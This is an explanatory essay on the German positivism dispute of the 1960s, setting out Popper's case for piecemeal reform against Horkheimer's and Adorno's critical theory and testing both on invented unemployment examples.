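# The positivism dispute and whether small reforms can cure society-wide ills

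## The dispute and the people in it

The positivism dispute (in German, *Positivismusstreit*) was a quarrel among German-speaking philosophers and sociologists about how to study society. It began in October 1961 at a meeting of the German Sociological Association in Tübingen, West Germany, where the philosopher Karl Popper and the philosopher and sociologist Theodor Adorno spoke on the logic of the social sciences. Two younger men, Hans Albert and Jürgen Habermas, continued it through the 1960s. Most of what they wrote concerns method, such as what counts as a test of a theory and whether sociologists can keep their values out of their research. At several points, though, they argue about the practical question of whether small reforms, which people can test and correct, can cure ills that come from the way a whole society works.

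Popper recommended piecemeal reform, which means changing one institution at a time, watching for unwanted effects and correcting them. For example, if a factory closes in a town and 500 people lose their jobs, the council might pay for a training scheme. After a year, it would compare the people who took the course with similar people who did not. If the trained group had found more work, the council would expand the scheme. If not, it would try something else.

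A critic might answer that the council has measured the wrong thing. If the town has only 100 vacancies, training changes who fills them but still leaves 400 people out of work. The cause would then be a cycle in which firms cut their payrolls because orders are falling, and the cuts leave households with less to spend, so orders fall at other firms too. No employer intends this result. A harm like this, caused by the way institutions fit together rather than by any single actor or rule, is a structural ill.

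The example does not settle the question, because the council is not the only possible reformer. A government could spend more, or a central bank could cut interest rates, and either could compare the outcome with what it had expected. Popper's examples of piecemeal reform included unemployment insurance and budgets to counter depressions. He considered a reform small if people could correct its mistakes without great difficulty. The two sides disagree about whether there are ills that no series of such reforms could cure, and about how anyone could find out.

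### Two kinds of criticism

Popper and Albert called their position critical rationalism. They held that nobody can finally justify any claim. Albert defended this with the Münchhausen trilemma, which he named after the baron who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Anyone who gives a reason for a claim must then give a reason for that reason. They can continue forever, circle back to an earlier reason, or stop somewhere and declare that point beyond question. None of these proves the claim. Albert concluded that people should expose their claims to criticism and keep, for the time being, those that survive. He applied this to politics as well as science, treating a policy as a proposal that officials learn from by looking for where it fails.

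Adorno and Habermas belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of thinkers around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt who called their work critical theory. Max Horkheimer, the institute's director, set out the idea in the 1930s. He argued that researchers in the ordinary sciences treat the social origin of their problems and the uses of their results as matters outside science. A critical theorist includes both in the subject and studies people as the producers of their whole way of life. Adorno concluded from this that sociologists must criticize society itself as well as theories and methods.

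The Frankfurt School used the word "totality" for society as a connected whole that shapes each of its parts and keeps itself going through them. Adorno wrote that this whole has no life of its own above its parts, and that nobody can understand a part without insight into the whole. In the example, the worker, the firm and the council all act under the pressure of a labour market that exists only through their actions. Habermas insisted in 1963 that a totality differs from what social scientists usually call a system, which is a set of interdependent variables that a researcher can link by mathematical functions.

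In 1970 Popper set Adorno's sentences beside a plain paraphrase, roughly that society consists of social relationships and that nobody can understand one of them without the rest. He called this trivial, though not mistaken. It matters whether he was right, because a reformer can accept the trivial version and carry on as before. Critical theory needs a stronger claim that gives a reformer some reason to expect failure.

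### The people

Karl Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna in a family of Jewish descent. He sided with the Communists for a few months in 1919, but broke with them after police shot young demonstrators and he saw that Marxist theory had led him to accept such deaths as a necessary sacrifice for a future society. In 1937, a year before Germany annexed Austria, he left for New Zealand. There he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he regarded as his war effort. In it he attacked thinkers who claimed to know where history was going, and made his main case for reform by small steps.

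Hans Albert came from Cologne, served in the German army during the war and received the Iron Cross, second class. He studied after the war and took up Popper's philosophy from reading his books. He later met Popper at the summer conferences in the Austrian village of Alpbach, which Albert attended from 1958. He lectured on logic and the economics of the welfare state, and held a chair at Mannheim from 1963. The subtitle of his autobiography describes a path from cultural pessimism to critical rationalism. He died in Heidelberg on 24 October 2023, aged 102.

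Theodor Adorno (1903–1969) was the son of a Frankfurt wine merchant of Jewish descent. The Nazis withdrew his right to teach in 1933. He went to Oxford and then, in 1938, to the United States, where he worked on *The Authoritarian Personality*, a study of the kind of character that responds to fascist propaganda. He returned to Frankfurt in 1949. Before the Tübingen meeting, Popper wrote to him that they lived in the best world there had ever been. Adorno answered that he could hardly believe this of the society that had produced Auschwitz.

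Jürgen Habermas belonged to a younger generation and grew up in Gummersbach, near Cologne. His father joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Habermas was in the junior section of the Hitler Youth. From August 1944 his detachment operated anti-aircraft guns on Germany's western front. In *Habermasovo detinjstvo* (2026), a chapter of Rolf Wiggershaus's biography in Serbian translation, Habermas recalls that radio reports of the Nuremberg trials and films about the camps made him and his contemporaries suddenly understand that they had been living in a criminal system. In July 1953, aged 24, he attacked the philosopher Martin Heidegger in a national newspaper over Heidegger's view of National Socialism. Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, dates the start of his public career, which lasted nearly three-quarters of a century, to that article. Habermas became Adorno's research assistant in 1956. He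 died on 14 March 2026, aged 96, and Verovšek (2026), in *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*, credits him with shaping the postwar order through both his theory and his political interventions.

Ralf Dahrendorf (1929–2009), a sociologist and later a liberal politician, wrote the report on the Tübingen discussion. His father had been a Social Democratic member of the German parliament. The Gestapo arrested Dahrendorf in 1944, when he was a schoolboy, for his part in a group opposed to the regime, and sent him to a camp.

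These lives explain why the five took the politics of a debate on method so seriously, but not which position each of them took. Popper and Adorno were born a year apart, both were of Jewish descent and both spent the war in exile. Popper came away distrusting anyone with a plan for the whole of society. Adorno worried about the society that had supplied fascism with its followers, and he thought much of it was still in place.

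### From Tübingen to the English edition

German social scientists had argued over related questions before. David Frisby describes these earlier disputes in his introduction to Adorno, Albert and colleagues (1976), *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology*, the English edition of the main texts. One took place in the Verein für Sozialpolitik, an association that economists and others founded in 1872 to promote social reform. The association opposed both the free-market economics of the Manchester School and revolutionary socialism. In 1909 its members argued over whether social science can establish what ought to happen. Max Weber, the most influential of them, held that it cannot, though he wanted the Verein to remain a place for political argument. Frisby traces the founding of the separate German Sociological Association, which hosted the Tübingen meeting half a century later, to this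 dispute.

The main dates of the positivism dispute are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Popper presents 27 theses at Tübingen in October and Adorno replies |
| 1962 | A Cologne sociology journal prints both papers and Dahrendorf's report |
| 1963 | Habermas takes up Adorno's side in a book for Adorno's sixtieth birthday |
| 1964 | Albert attacks Habermas in "The Myth of Total Reason"; Habermas answers |
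| 1965 | Albert publishes his rejoinder, "Behind Positivism's Back?" |
| 1968 | Harald Pilot, a new participant, criticises Habermas's philosophy of history |
| 1969 | The German volume appears, with a long introduction by Adorno |
| 1970 | Popper reviews it under the title "Reason or Revolution?" |
| 1976 | The English edition appears and includes Popper's review |

The 1969 volume gave the dispute its lasting shape, and Popper and Albert both resented it. Albert had agreed to a plain reprint of the original exchange, but publication was delayed by three years while the book grew. Popper complained that Adorno had 94 pages at the front, against 20 for the address that started the dispute, and that nobody had seriously discussed any of his 27 theses. Popper had a stake in the matter, and he was wrong to call both of Adorno's opening pieces new, since one dates from 1957. But he was right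 about the imbalance. In the English edition, Adorno's two pieces fill 86 pages before Popper's address, which takes up 18.

### Why the name misleads

Positivism, broadly, is the view that the methods of the natural sciences are the only source of real knowledge. The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave it its classic form in the nineteenth century. In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, developed a stricter version called logical positivism, which held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it.

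Nobody in the dispute called himself a positivist. Popper had criticised the Vienna Circle in his first book, *Logik der Forschung* (1934). He argued that no number of observations can verify a general law but one contrary case can refute it, so scientists advance by making bold guesses and trying to refute them. He also held that untestable statements may still have meaning. Two leading members of the Circle nevertheless published the book in a series they edited, and Popper blamed this for the belief that he had been a member. Dahrendorf remarked that a "third man", a believer in pure fact-gathering whom both speakers opposed, had dominated the discussion at Tübingen. Frisby accepts that the title *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* is a misnomer.

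Adorno knew of the objection. In a 1969 footnote he granted that Popper and Albert kept their distance from logical positivism, but he still called them positivists. He and Habermas used the word more broadly. For Habermas, positivism's fault was equating knowledge with science, and reason in general with scientific reason. In this sense the charge has some merit, since Popper did hold that the natural sciences and the humanities share a single method of conjecture and refutation. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher once close to Popper's views, thought Habermas seemed justified in using the label, because critical rationalists had extended a theory of science to politics and even to private life. Popper replied that a word used so broadly would cover anyone interested in natural science, including Marx and Engels.

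The label "positivist" also carried a political accusation, which Popper understood to be that a positivist's method commits him to defending society as it is. The unemployment example shows most clearly how this bears on reform. If only tested statements about particular measures count as knowledge, the council can learn whether its training scheme works, but the claim that the economy itself produces unemployment may never be judged. Popper thought the accusation plainly false and pointed out that he had argued for gradual reform for decades.

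### Reformers against revolutionaries?

Summaries of the dispute often describe Popper and Albert as reformers and the Frankfurt School as revolutionaries. Popper is partly responsible, because he titled his 1970 review "Reason or Revolution?" and named revolution versus piecemeal reform as the substantial issue between himself and the Frankfurt School.

The essays in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* do not divide neatly between revolutionaries and reformers. Adorno told the Tübingen meeting that anyone who behaved as if he could change the world tomorrow would be a liar. He wanted a theory that could criticise the whole of society, but he offered no plan for overthrowing it. Horkheimer thought Habermas too radical, and in 1958 he pressed Adorno to dismiss him. Popper did not reject every kind of revolution. He described his account of science as a theory of intellectual revolutions,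 and he thought intellectuals had a duty to work for one revolution in particular, the replacement of violence by rational criticism. He wrote that some political revolutions are better than others, and that most have produced societies very different from the ones their makers wanted.

Reform was not the declared subject of the exchange either. Popper admitted in 1970 that at Tübingen he should have attacked the Frankfurt School with the arguments of *The Open Society* and *The Poverty of Historicism*, his two books on politics and history. He had left them out because his topic was the logic of the social sciences, and he did not think they belonged to it.

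## Small reforms or the structure of society: the two positions before 1961

Both sides had worked out their views on social change years before the Tübingen meeting, and neither had written with the other in mind. Horkheimer set out the Frankfurt School's position in 1937, in exile in New York, before Popper had published anything on politics. Popper wrote his case for piecemeal reform during the war, mainly against Plato and Marx. Adorno's 1957 contribution is an essay on survey research, not reform, so its bearing on reformers is an inference.

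### Popper's argument for changing one thing at a time

Nicholas Maxwell (2017), in a chapter titled *The Open Society*, dates the start of Popper's political writing to March 1938, when Hitler occupied Austria. Popper had long thought that the socialists of Germany and Austria were unwittingly helping the fascists, and he blamed the influence of Marxism. He had kept this to himself to avoid weakening Hitler's opponents. After the occupation he began *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. Its passages on Plato grew into a separate work.

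Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), like *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacked historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws of development and that a scholar who discovers them can foretell the future. Some writers of the time argued, for example, that modern industry could not continue without collectivist planning, and that totalitarian rule was therefore inevitable. Popper replied that no science can make such prophecies and that they discourage people from attempting reform. If the future depends on what people do, they need a method for improving their institutions. He described one in chapter 9 of *The Open Society* and again in *The Poverty of Historicism*.

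Popper thought social science was most useful when it showed people what they could not achieve, as an engineer knows that nobody can carry water in a sieve. For example, he held that no government can introduce tariffs on farm produce and also reduce the cost of living, or have full employment without inflation. He also held that every political reform has some repercussions that are undesirable from the reformer's own point of view.

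Reformers therefore have to look for unwanted effects and find out which measure caused them. Suppose a government introduces health insurance and hospital queues then grow. Officials would probably suspect the insurance. But if the government also nationalised the drug industry, banned private practice and changed the way it pays doctors that year, any of the four measures could have lengthened the queues, alone or in combination. Popper said that when so much happens at once, nobody can tell which measure is responsible for which result. He concluded that people learn most by altering one institution at a time. *The Poverty of Historicism*, as quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, describes the piecemeal engineer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

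To the objection that engineers build whole machines from a single blueprint, Popper replied that they can do so because they have already made and corrected many mistakes with the parts and with earlier models. Nobody has comparable experience of building a whole society. He also argued that a social experiment can teach us something without covering the whole of society. A new tax, a new kind of life insurance and, on a small scale, the opening of a shop are all experiments, and each affects the rest of society without anyone having to redesign it.

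Popper thought that full control of a society was impossible, since each new control creates new relations that the planner must then control as well. If a government fixes the price of bread, for example, it also has to oversee the dealings between bakers and price inspectors. Planners who attempt sweeping changes run into more surprises than cautious ones and have to improvise one repair after another, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

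Popper also expected that any attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint would require strong central rule by a few people and would probably lead to dictatorship. He argued that even a well-meaning dictator would hear little about measures that had failed, because people who fear punishment do not complain. The utopian engineer would be in a worse position, because rebuilding a society causes many people hardship for years. The engineer would expect complaints and, in suppressing the unreasonable ones, would suppress reasonable criticism too. In *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper added that a ruler can centralise power but not the knowledge spread over many individual minds.

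The people building a new society may also decide to reshape those who do not fit it. Popper pointed out that this removes any chance of testing the plan, because anyone who dislikes the result can be dismissed as not yet fit to live in it.

Popper's remaining argument was that reformers should fight the worst evils in society rather than seek its greatest good. People who suffer can judge for themselves that something is wrong, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them. It is much harder to reason about an ideal society, which nobody has lived in. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argued that science cannot settle which ultimate ideal is right, so utopians with rival ideals must either win each other over or crush each other. He recommended working directly against specific miseries, for example by guaranteeing everybody a minimum income or building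 hospitals to fight disease.

### How large a small reform may be

The word "piecemeal" suggests modest reforms, and Popper's list in *The Open Society* supports that impression. It includes unemployment insurance, anti-depression budgets, health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. He described these as blueprints for single institutions.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper allowed much more. He wrote that constitutional reform falls well within the scope of the piecemeal method, and that a government could change the class structure of society through a series of reforms with a common tendency, such as making incomes more equal. He expected readers to ask how this differed from utopian engineering, and he located the difference in the reformers' outlook, without drawing a precise line. The piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while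 the utopian has decided in advance that only complete reconstruction will do. In practice, he wrote, the two differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises.

A new constitution therefore counts as piecemeal if its drafters can observe its effects and amend it. By the same standard (the example is not Popper's), a government could nationalise one railway company, compare it with the others and sell it again if the results were poor. It could not learn much by nationalising every industry within a year. This broad definition matters to the dispute because critics of piecemeal reform often have only the insurance schemes in mind. Popper thought that reforms of the kind he recommended had already changed capitalism almost beyond recognition.

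He never listed the conditions for the method in one place, but his argument depends on five of them:

| Condition | What the method needs it for |
|---|---|
| A visible harm | Reformers begin with suffering that people can recognise and report |
| A traceable cause | Reformers must be able to connect a change in the result with a change in the institution |
| A reversible step | A government must be able to undo a mistake at a bearable cost |
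| Free critics | People whom the reform hurts must be able to say so without fear |
| Power to correct | Somebody must be able to act on the complaints, even against opposition |

Popper defended democracy as the only framework that permits reform without violence, and so allows people to use reason in politics. He thought violent resistance could be justified under a tyranny that made such reform impossible, provided its aim was to establish a democracy.

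### Horkheimer on abuses and the social structure

Horkheimer's *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937) contrasts two ways of using knowledge. The first, which he called traditional theory, consists of conditional statements. If circumstances a, b, c and d hold, researchers expect result q; if d is missing, they expect r. Scientists check such statements against facts and revise them, and others use them to control nature or particular economic mechanisms. Horkheimer thought this work would remain necessary in any future society and that critical theorists should draw on it.

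Horkheimer held that critical theory does not aim simply to eliminate one abuse or another, because the theorist regards abuses as "necessarily connected with the way in which the social structure is organized". Nor does the theorist try to make any element of the structure work better. Horkheimer distrusted the words "better", "useful" and "productive" as they were then used, since a measure may count as useful only because it serves the existing order.

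Horkheimer's examples included unemployment, economic crises, militarisation and regimes of terror. He said that people in earlier periods might have suffered because their technology was limited, but that by 1937 they had the technical means to provide for everyone. He blamed the way society entrusts these means to private interests that work against one another. Firms produce for people whose claims have power behind them, with hardly any regard for the life of the community as a whole. Each person looks after himself, and these separate actions produce a framework that nobody chose. Horkheimer argued that because human action produces this framework, human beings could also plan it.

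Horkheimer explained how the harms arise by starting with a simple economy based on the exchange of goods, which he took to be the basic relation of modern society. He then added further facts, such as large money reserves, foreign trade and the finding that under certain conditions the poorest have the most children. From these he derived what Marx had called the industrial reserve army, a standing pool of unemployed workers, and with it recurring crises. He thought this kind of economy had at first brought progress and personal freedom, but would go on to produce ever sharper tensions, lead to wars and revolutions, and finally drive humanity into "a new barbarism".

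Horkheimer argued that a government may relieve one crisis but leaves in place the social arrangement that produces the next. This goes well beyond the claim that Popper later called trivial.

Horkheimer was therefore doubtful about gradual progress. He wrote that the change critical theorists seek does not come about gradually, so they cannot point to slow but steady success. He contrasted this with fertiliser and medical treatment, which achieve something even when the theory behind them needs revision. In a footnote he extended the comparison to the use of economic knowledge in economic policy. This is an important concession, since Popper's unemployment insurance is an example of such policy. Horkheimer also granted that some groups had won material improvements through their growing powers of resistance, and that critical theory had indirectly helped them. He denied that such groups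 would spread until they became the new society, because the existing one uses its material and ideological power to maintain privileges.

A postscript from the same year applied this to government control of the economy. Horkheimer, thinking of fascism, wrote that the historical meaning of state control of industry, and even of widespread satisfaction among the masses, depends on the whole to which they belong. A theorist would have to examine each state separately to see whether it was moving towards a higher form of economic life. Registered unemployment in Germany fell from about six million early in 1933 to under one million in 1937, while the Nazi government rearmed and destroyed the trade unions. Popper would not have counted this as successful reform either, since the government had removed every free critic.

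### How far Popper's arguments reach Horkheimer

Popper's attack on blueprints does not quite fit Horkheimer, who had none. *Traditional and Critical Theory* describes the future only as a community of free people with equal chances to develop, and contains no design for a parliament, a bank or a factory. But Popper's argument about traceable effects still applies to him, because changing the basic economic relation also changes many other things, and without a blueprint there is even less to compare the results with.

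The charge of historicism is harder to judge. Horkheimer predicted increasing tension and thought the class relationship would stay constant until society as a whole changed. But he also criticised people who see themselves as onlookers at a mighty process they can foresee but not alter. He summarised the critical attitude as the view that things need not be as they are and that people can change them. He also denied that society should resemble an organism, which he called a form of deadened existence. Popper associated talk of social wholes with the wish for total control, whereas Horkheimer complained that society as a whole already controlled its members.

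Popper's logical objection to studying wholes also leaves room for Horkheimer's claim. *The Poverty of Historicism* distinguishes two meanings of "whole". In the first, a whole is the sum of all a thing's properties and relations, which nobody can study or change. In the second, it is the features that make a thing an organised structure, such as the order of the notes in a melody. Popper accepted that scientists can study wholes of the second kind. Horkheimer claimed that one feature, exchange, organises the rest. He may have been wrong, but he could make this claim without knowing everything about society.

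### Adorno on what surveys measure

"Sociology and Empirical Research", which Adorno published in a volume for the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, is the earliest of the texts that he and his colleagues reprinted. In it he criticised researchers who treat the opinions and attitudes they collect as the basic facts about society. He argued that they neglect "societal objectivity", the conditions, institutions and forces within which people act.

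Adorno imagined a survey showing, with overwhelming statistical evidence, that workers no longer thought of themselves as workers and denied that a proletariat existed. He said this would not prove that there was none. The researcher would have to compare the answers with the respondents' position in production, whether they controlled the means of production, and how much social power they had. He still saw a use for the survey, which would raise the questions of how people had come to think this way and whether their thinking had changed anything essential in society.

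The example reflects the same view of exchange that Horkheimer held. Adorno argued that exchange value exists only because people reckon with it, yet it dominates their needs. For instance, a house may stand empty while a family nearby has nowhere to live, because the family cannot pay the price. Everyone involved may know of the need and still have to act on the price.

Adorno also doubted that researchers could turn a theory of society into ordinary hypotheses without losing something. A hypothesis predicts what regularly happens, and those regularities are products of the society the theorist wants to criticise. He wrote that an individual observation that confirms such a theory belongs to the same web of delusion the theorist is trying to see through.

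This gives two warnings about reform. People may say that a scheme has solved their problem because they have come to accept what caused it. And a long record of what reforms have achieved under present arrangements does not show what people could achieve under others. Szrot's *Popper, Adorno, and the Methodology Dispute* summarises an article by the philosopher Robert D'Amico that draws a similar contrast between the two thinkers. For Popper, theory can identify limited areas for change, but the unforeseen effects of a utopian transformation cancel its intended benefits. Adorno saw critical theory as opposed to treating knowledge as a mere instrument, so he valued the utopian demand above the demand for practical solutions.

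### One scheme, judged both ways

Unemployment insurance is a good test case because it is on Popper's own list. Take a country with ten million workers, in which a slump puts a million of them out of work about every eight years. In the last slump, 600,000 of the million fell into poverty. Parliament then introduces insurance that pays half of a person's former wage for six months. When the next slump comes, a million people lose their jobs again, but only 200,000 become poor. (All the figures are invented.)

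A reformer of Popper's kind would compare poverty before and after the scheme, or between regions that adopted it at different times. He would also look for side effects, such as employers dismissing people more readily once the fund bears part of the cost, or some claimants taking longer to find work. He would ask who the 200,000 were, and if most had been out of work for more than six months, Parliament could extend the payments and check again in the next slump. He would call the scheme a success if it had reduced poverty without causing something worse, but would still want to improve it.

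Horkheimer could accept every one of these figures. He would compare the insurance to a medical treatment that eases an illness. He would point to the figure that did not change, the million people who lose their jobs each time, and ask who decides whether factories stay open, and on what grounds. For him, success would mean that people jointly decided what to produce, so that a fall in profits no longer left them without a livelihood. If interviewers found that four in five workers considered the problem solved, Adorno would compare this answer with the fact that the same workers could still lose their jobs through decisions they had no say in.

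So far the two sides are mostly measuring different things, but they disagree about what happens next. Popper's reformer also sees the million people who lose their jobs and treats them as the next problem to solve. He might propose that the government spend more when orders fall, which is the purpose of an anti-depression budget. Suppose it does so, and over the next three slumps the number falls to 700,000, then 500,000 and then 300,000. Popper could say that a series of small steps had reached the cause.

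Horkheimer expected the tensions to grow sharper, so this result would count against him. He could reply that the harm had moved elsewhere, for example into inflation or a dependence on arms contracts. That is worth checking, and Popper's own rule about full employment and inflation gives a reformer a reason to do so. But the reply helps Horkheimer only if he says where the harm has gone and somebody finds it there.

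### Where Popper's argument is weakest

Popper's method starts from harms that people notice, such as poverty and hunger. People may not notice a harm that builds up slowly or that they have learned to regard as normal, as in Adorno's example of the workers. Popper said that those who suffer can judge for themselves. They can tell that they are suffering, but not necessarily why, or whether another arrangement would spare them. For example, they may blame themselves for losing a job when half the town has lost work too.

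Agreement on evils is also less simple than Popper suggested. If he was right that full employment brings inflation, a government that cures unemployment makes inflation worse. People without work and people living on savings may agree that both are bad and still disagree about which to fight first. This disagreement is milder than one between rival utopias, but settling it requires a judgement about what matters more in a society, which people cannot reach just by seeing the two harms.

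The rule of altering one institution at a time also has a gap, because some changes work only together. If a government cuts working hours to spread jobs, firms' costs may rise and employment may fall. If it subsidises wages instead, firms may take the money without hiring. Both measures together might create jobs, but a reformer who tries each alone and withdraws it when it fails will never find out. Popper could answer that he allowed large reforms, so a government may test the two as a package. That is a sound answer, but it requires someone to have a theory of how the institutions fit together first. A critic could also object that by refusing to draw a line between piecemeal and utopian reform, Popper made it easy to call every success piecemeal and every disaster utopian. His own standard for a good theory, that it should rule something out, suggests that reformers should state in advance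 which effects they expect to be able to trace.

Horkheimer's essay casts most doubt on one condition, the power to correct. He described how managers had taken control of large companies from their legal owners, and how their influence had spread from the lower courts and offices to the higher ones and finally to the state. If that is right, the people whom a reform threatens can block it, however clearly others see the harm. Popper thought economic power could be nearly as dangerous as physical violence, but he held that a democratic state could control it and should protect the economically weak from the strong. The Marxist philosopher Maurice Cornforth later used Popper's own vocabulary against him in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*. Cornforth (1968) called a society open when nothing stops individuals from developing their abilities and when its members can decide to change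 its institutions so that people live more fully and freely. By that definition, a society where critics may speak freely is still partly closed if their criticism changes nothing.

### Where the Frankfurt argument is weakest

Horkheimer wanted theory to guide a struggle, but he admitted that it could not be used to judge how well the struggle was going. He wrote that there are no general criteria for judging critical theory as a whole, and that people will know which transitional phases mattered, and which preliminary stages were worth having, only when the new society exists. Playing on the proverb that the proof of the pudding is in the eating, he wrote that "the eating here is still in the future". This would have been little help to someone in 1937 deciding whether to support an insurance bill, because the bill might be a step forward or one of the apparent victories that Horkheimer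 thought could later prove to be blunders.

Horkheimer also weakened the checks that other people might provide. He said that the workers' situation does not guarantee that they see it correctly, that every class may be under the influence of ideology, and that truth may lie with small groups. He also held that majority support would not make the theory better. Each of these claims may be true, but together they leave a mistaken group with few ways to discover its mistake, which was Popper's complaint about the utopian engineer. Horkheimer did not want such a group to rule. He condemned movements in which discipline had driven out freedom, and said they then interest only their own bureaucracy. But he named no institution that would prevent this.

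The word "necessarily" causes another difficulty. By Horkheimer's own account, every step in the derivation from exchange to crisis relies on ordinary knowledge from the sciences and history. The statement about the birth rate of the poorest is one of these steps. If families change, or if a government learns to manage demand, a step no longer holds and the conclusion becomes less certain. Horkheimer expected such changes to alter the theory's emphasis, but thought its foundations would stay the same until society itself changed. He did not explain what would persuade him that a foundation no longer held. He also did not say which abuses belong to the structure and which a government could remove on its own, as many governments had already removed young children from factories.

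Adorno's essay raises a similar problem about evidence. If every observation belongs to the web of delusion, then so do the observations that led him to suspect one. His example of the workers is more persuasive than this general statement because it corrects one kind of evidence with another. An empirical sociologist could find out who owns a factory, who can dismiss whom, and how often workers have overturned a management decision, and a reformer of Popper's kind could use these facts too.

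## What Popper and Adorno said at Tübingen in 1961

The planners of the Tübingen session chose the logic of the social sciences as its topic because they hoped a debate on method would bring other disagreements into the open. Dahrendorf reported that German sociologists differed in their moral and political attitudes as well as in how they did research. Marius Strubenhoff, in *The Positivism Dispute in German Sociology, 1954–1970* (2018), traces the meeting to a quarrel between the Frankfurt School and advocates of empirical sociology that began in the mid-1950s. He treats Popper as less central to it than most accounts do.

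According to *The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* (2023), which draws on Strubenhoff's research, the empirical sociologists treated certain facts as fixed limits that no theory could question, and wanted social science to help officials govern within them. The conference planners expected Popper to represent something like this side, but he was a poor choice because he, like Adorno, thought people can improve their societies by what they choose to do.

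Neither Popper nor Adorno mentioned reform in his address, so any connection between the addresses and reform has to be inferred. They turned to politics in the closing discussion.

### Popper on problems and criticism

Popper began by claiming that we know a great deal but that our ignorance is boundless, because each problem we solve uncovers others. His fourth thesis was that knowledge starts from problems, not from observations or data collection, and he defined a problem as the discovery that something is wrong with what we thought we knew. For example, officials might believe that a town's training courses lead to jobs, and then learn that most of last year's trainees are still out of work. They now have a problem to investigate because the figure conflicts with what they expected.

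In the fifth thesis Popper added that serious practical problems had often led to important research, and he named poverty, illiteracy, political suppression and uncertainty about legal rights. His social scientist can therefore start from a harm that people recognise, as his reformer does.

Popper's sixth thesis, which he called his main one, extends the method of guess and refutation from his first book to the social sciences. Researchers accept a solution that survives criticism mainly as worth criticizing further. They exclude a proposal as unscientific if it is not open to relevant criticism, though perhaps only temporarily. Popper described this method as a consciously critical development of trial and error. In his books he had recommended much the same method to reformers, who would test institutions instead of theories.

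Popper treated deductive logic as the instrument of this criticism. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. In the town, the premises might be the theory that people with the right skills find work and the assumption that the course teaches those skills. Together they imply that the trainees will find jobs. If the trainees do not, the officials know that at least one premise is false but not which. They have to examine the course separately from the theory, for example by asking employers to assess the trainees. Popper's advice to alter one institution at a time similarly helps reformers locate their mistakes.

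Popper also had to explain why anyone should trust the critics. He told the meeting about a four-day conference at which a social anthropologist kept silent for the first two days, then announced that he had come to study the others' verbal behaviour, such as who tried to dominate the group and how the rest resisted. When Popper asked whether he had any comment on the arguments themselves, the anthropologist replied that he had not been able to follow them in detail, and that getting involved in them would have endangered his objectivity. Popper thought this position absurd, because such a detached observer never asks whether what people say is true.

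In theses 11 to 13, Popper argued that natural scientists are as partisan as anyone else, and that science is objective because scientists criticise one another. Such criticism requires rival schools, a critical tradition, competing journals and publishers, congresses, and a state that tolerates free discussion. He said a researcher's social background affects the work in the short run but tends to lose its influence in the long run.

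A government that wants to learn from its reforms needs similar arrangements, since officials are partisan too. But mutual criticism removes a bias only if some of the critics do not share it. For example, if every labour economist in a country assumes that married women do not want paid work, none of them will ask why the unemployment figures leave these women out. Popper could answer that free discussion allows the women themselves, or economists from elsewhere, to object, and that eventually they will. This is a good answer if there are outsiders and people listen to them. It is less reassuring when nearly everyone in a society shares the assumption, and Adorno was mainly interested in assumptions of that kind.

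### Popper on harms that nobody intends

The theses closest to the subject of reform come near the end of Popper's address. In the twenty-third, he said that sociologists constantly have to explain the unintended and often unwanted consequences of human action. His example was competition, which most competitors would rather do without but which arises from their deliberate actions. Nobody can explain it by examining any one competitor's mind.

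In theses 25 to 27, Popper proposed a method for explaining people's actions, which he called situational logic. The researcher describes a person's situation in enough detail to show that the action was appropriate to it. Wishes and memories enter the description as the person's aims and information. To explain something Charlemagne did, for instance, a historian works out what he wanted and knew, until readers can see that they would have acted in a similar way in his place. Popper admitted that such reconstructions are too simple and therefore generally false, but he held that they can come close to the truth and that other people can correct them. If a newly found letter shows that Charlemagne knew more than the historian had assumed, the historian must revise the account.

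Popper said the situation also includes other people and social institutions, such as a grocer's shop, the police, the law and the state. He insisted that only individuals act, whether in, for or through institutions. He ended by suggesting that sociologists might build a theory of the intended and unintended institutional consequences of purposeful action.

This gave Popper a way to describe a structural ill without the word "totality". In a cycle of falling orders and dismissals, each employer does what almost anyone with the same wages to pay would do. A reformer who understands the employers' situation can look for what to change in it. For example, the government might pay part of the wages during a slump, so that dismissing people no longer makes sense.

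On the narrower reading in *The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate*, Popper's rules confine researchers to limited technical matters, such as interest rates and insurance premiums, and rule out any question about society as a whole. Popper did want to exclude claims that nobody could criticise. But this reading leaves out his twenty-third thesis and the theory he suggested at the end, both of which concern results that spread well beyond the people who cause them. Interest rates are also an odd example of a limited matter, since they affect every firm and household with a debt.

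The same article makes the stronger claim that capitalism could not be one element of a situation among others, because it would shape all the other elements and even the way researchers build their model. A researcher could reply by adding parts of capitalism to the model one at a time, such as the firm's need for profit and the worker's need for a wage. Adorno would still have asked whether all the parts together leave out what connects them.

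### Adorno on contradictions in society

Adorno began by saying that he agreed with Popper on a surprising number of points. He shared Popper's low opinion of social scientists who copy what they take to be the methods of natural science, and he liked the story of the anthropologist, which he called "good Hegel". The compliment was also a joke, because Popper had attacked the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) at length in *The Open Society*.

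Popper and Adorno first disagreed about what a problem is. Popper defined it as a conflict between supposed knowledge and supposed facts, which people deal with by improving what they know. Adorno held that the conflict may lie in the facts themselves. He argued that society is itself a problem because it keeps its members alive while threatening them with ruin. He expected the objection that he was using "problem" to mean both a difficulty in a theory and a bad state of the world, and answered that separating the two completely makes a fetish of science.

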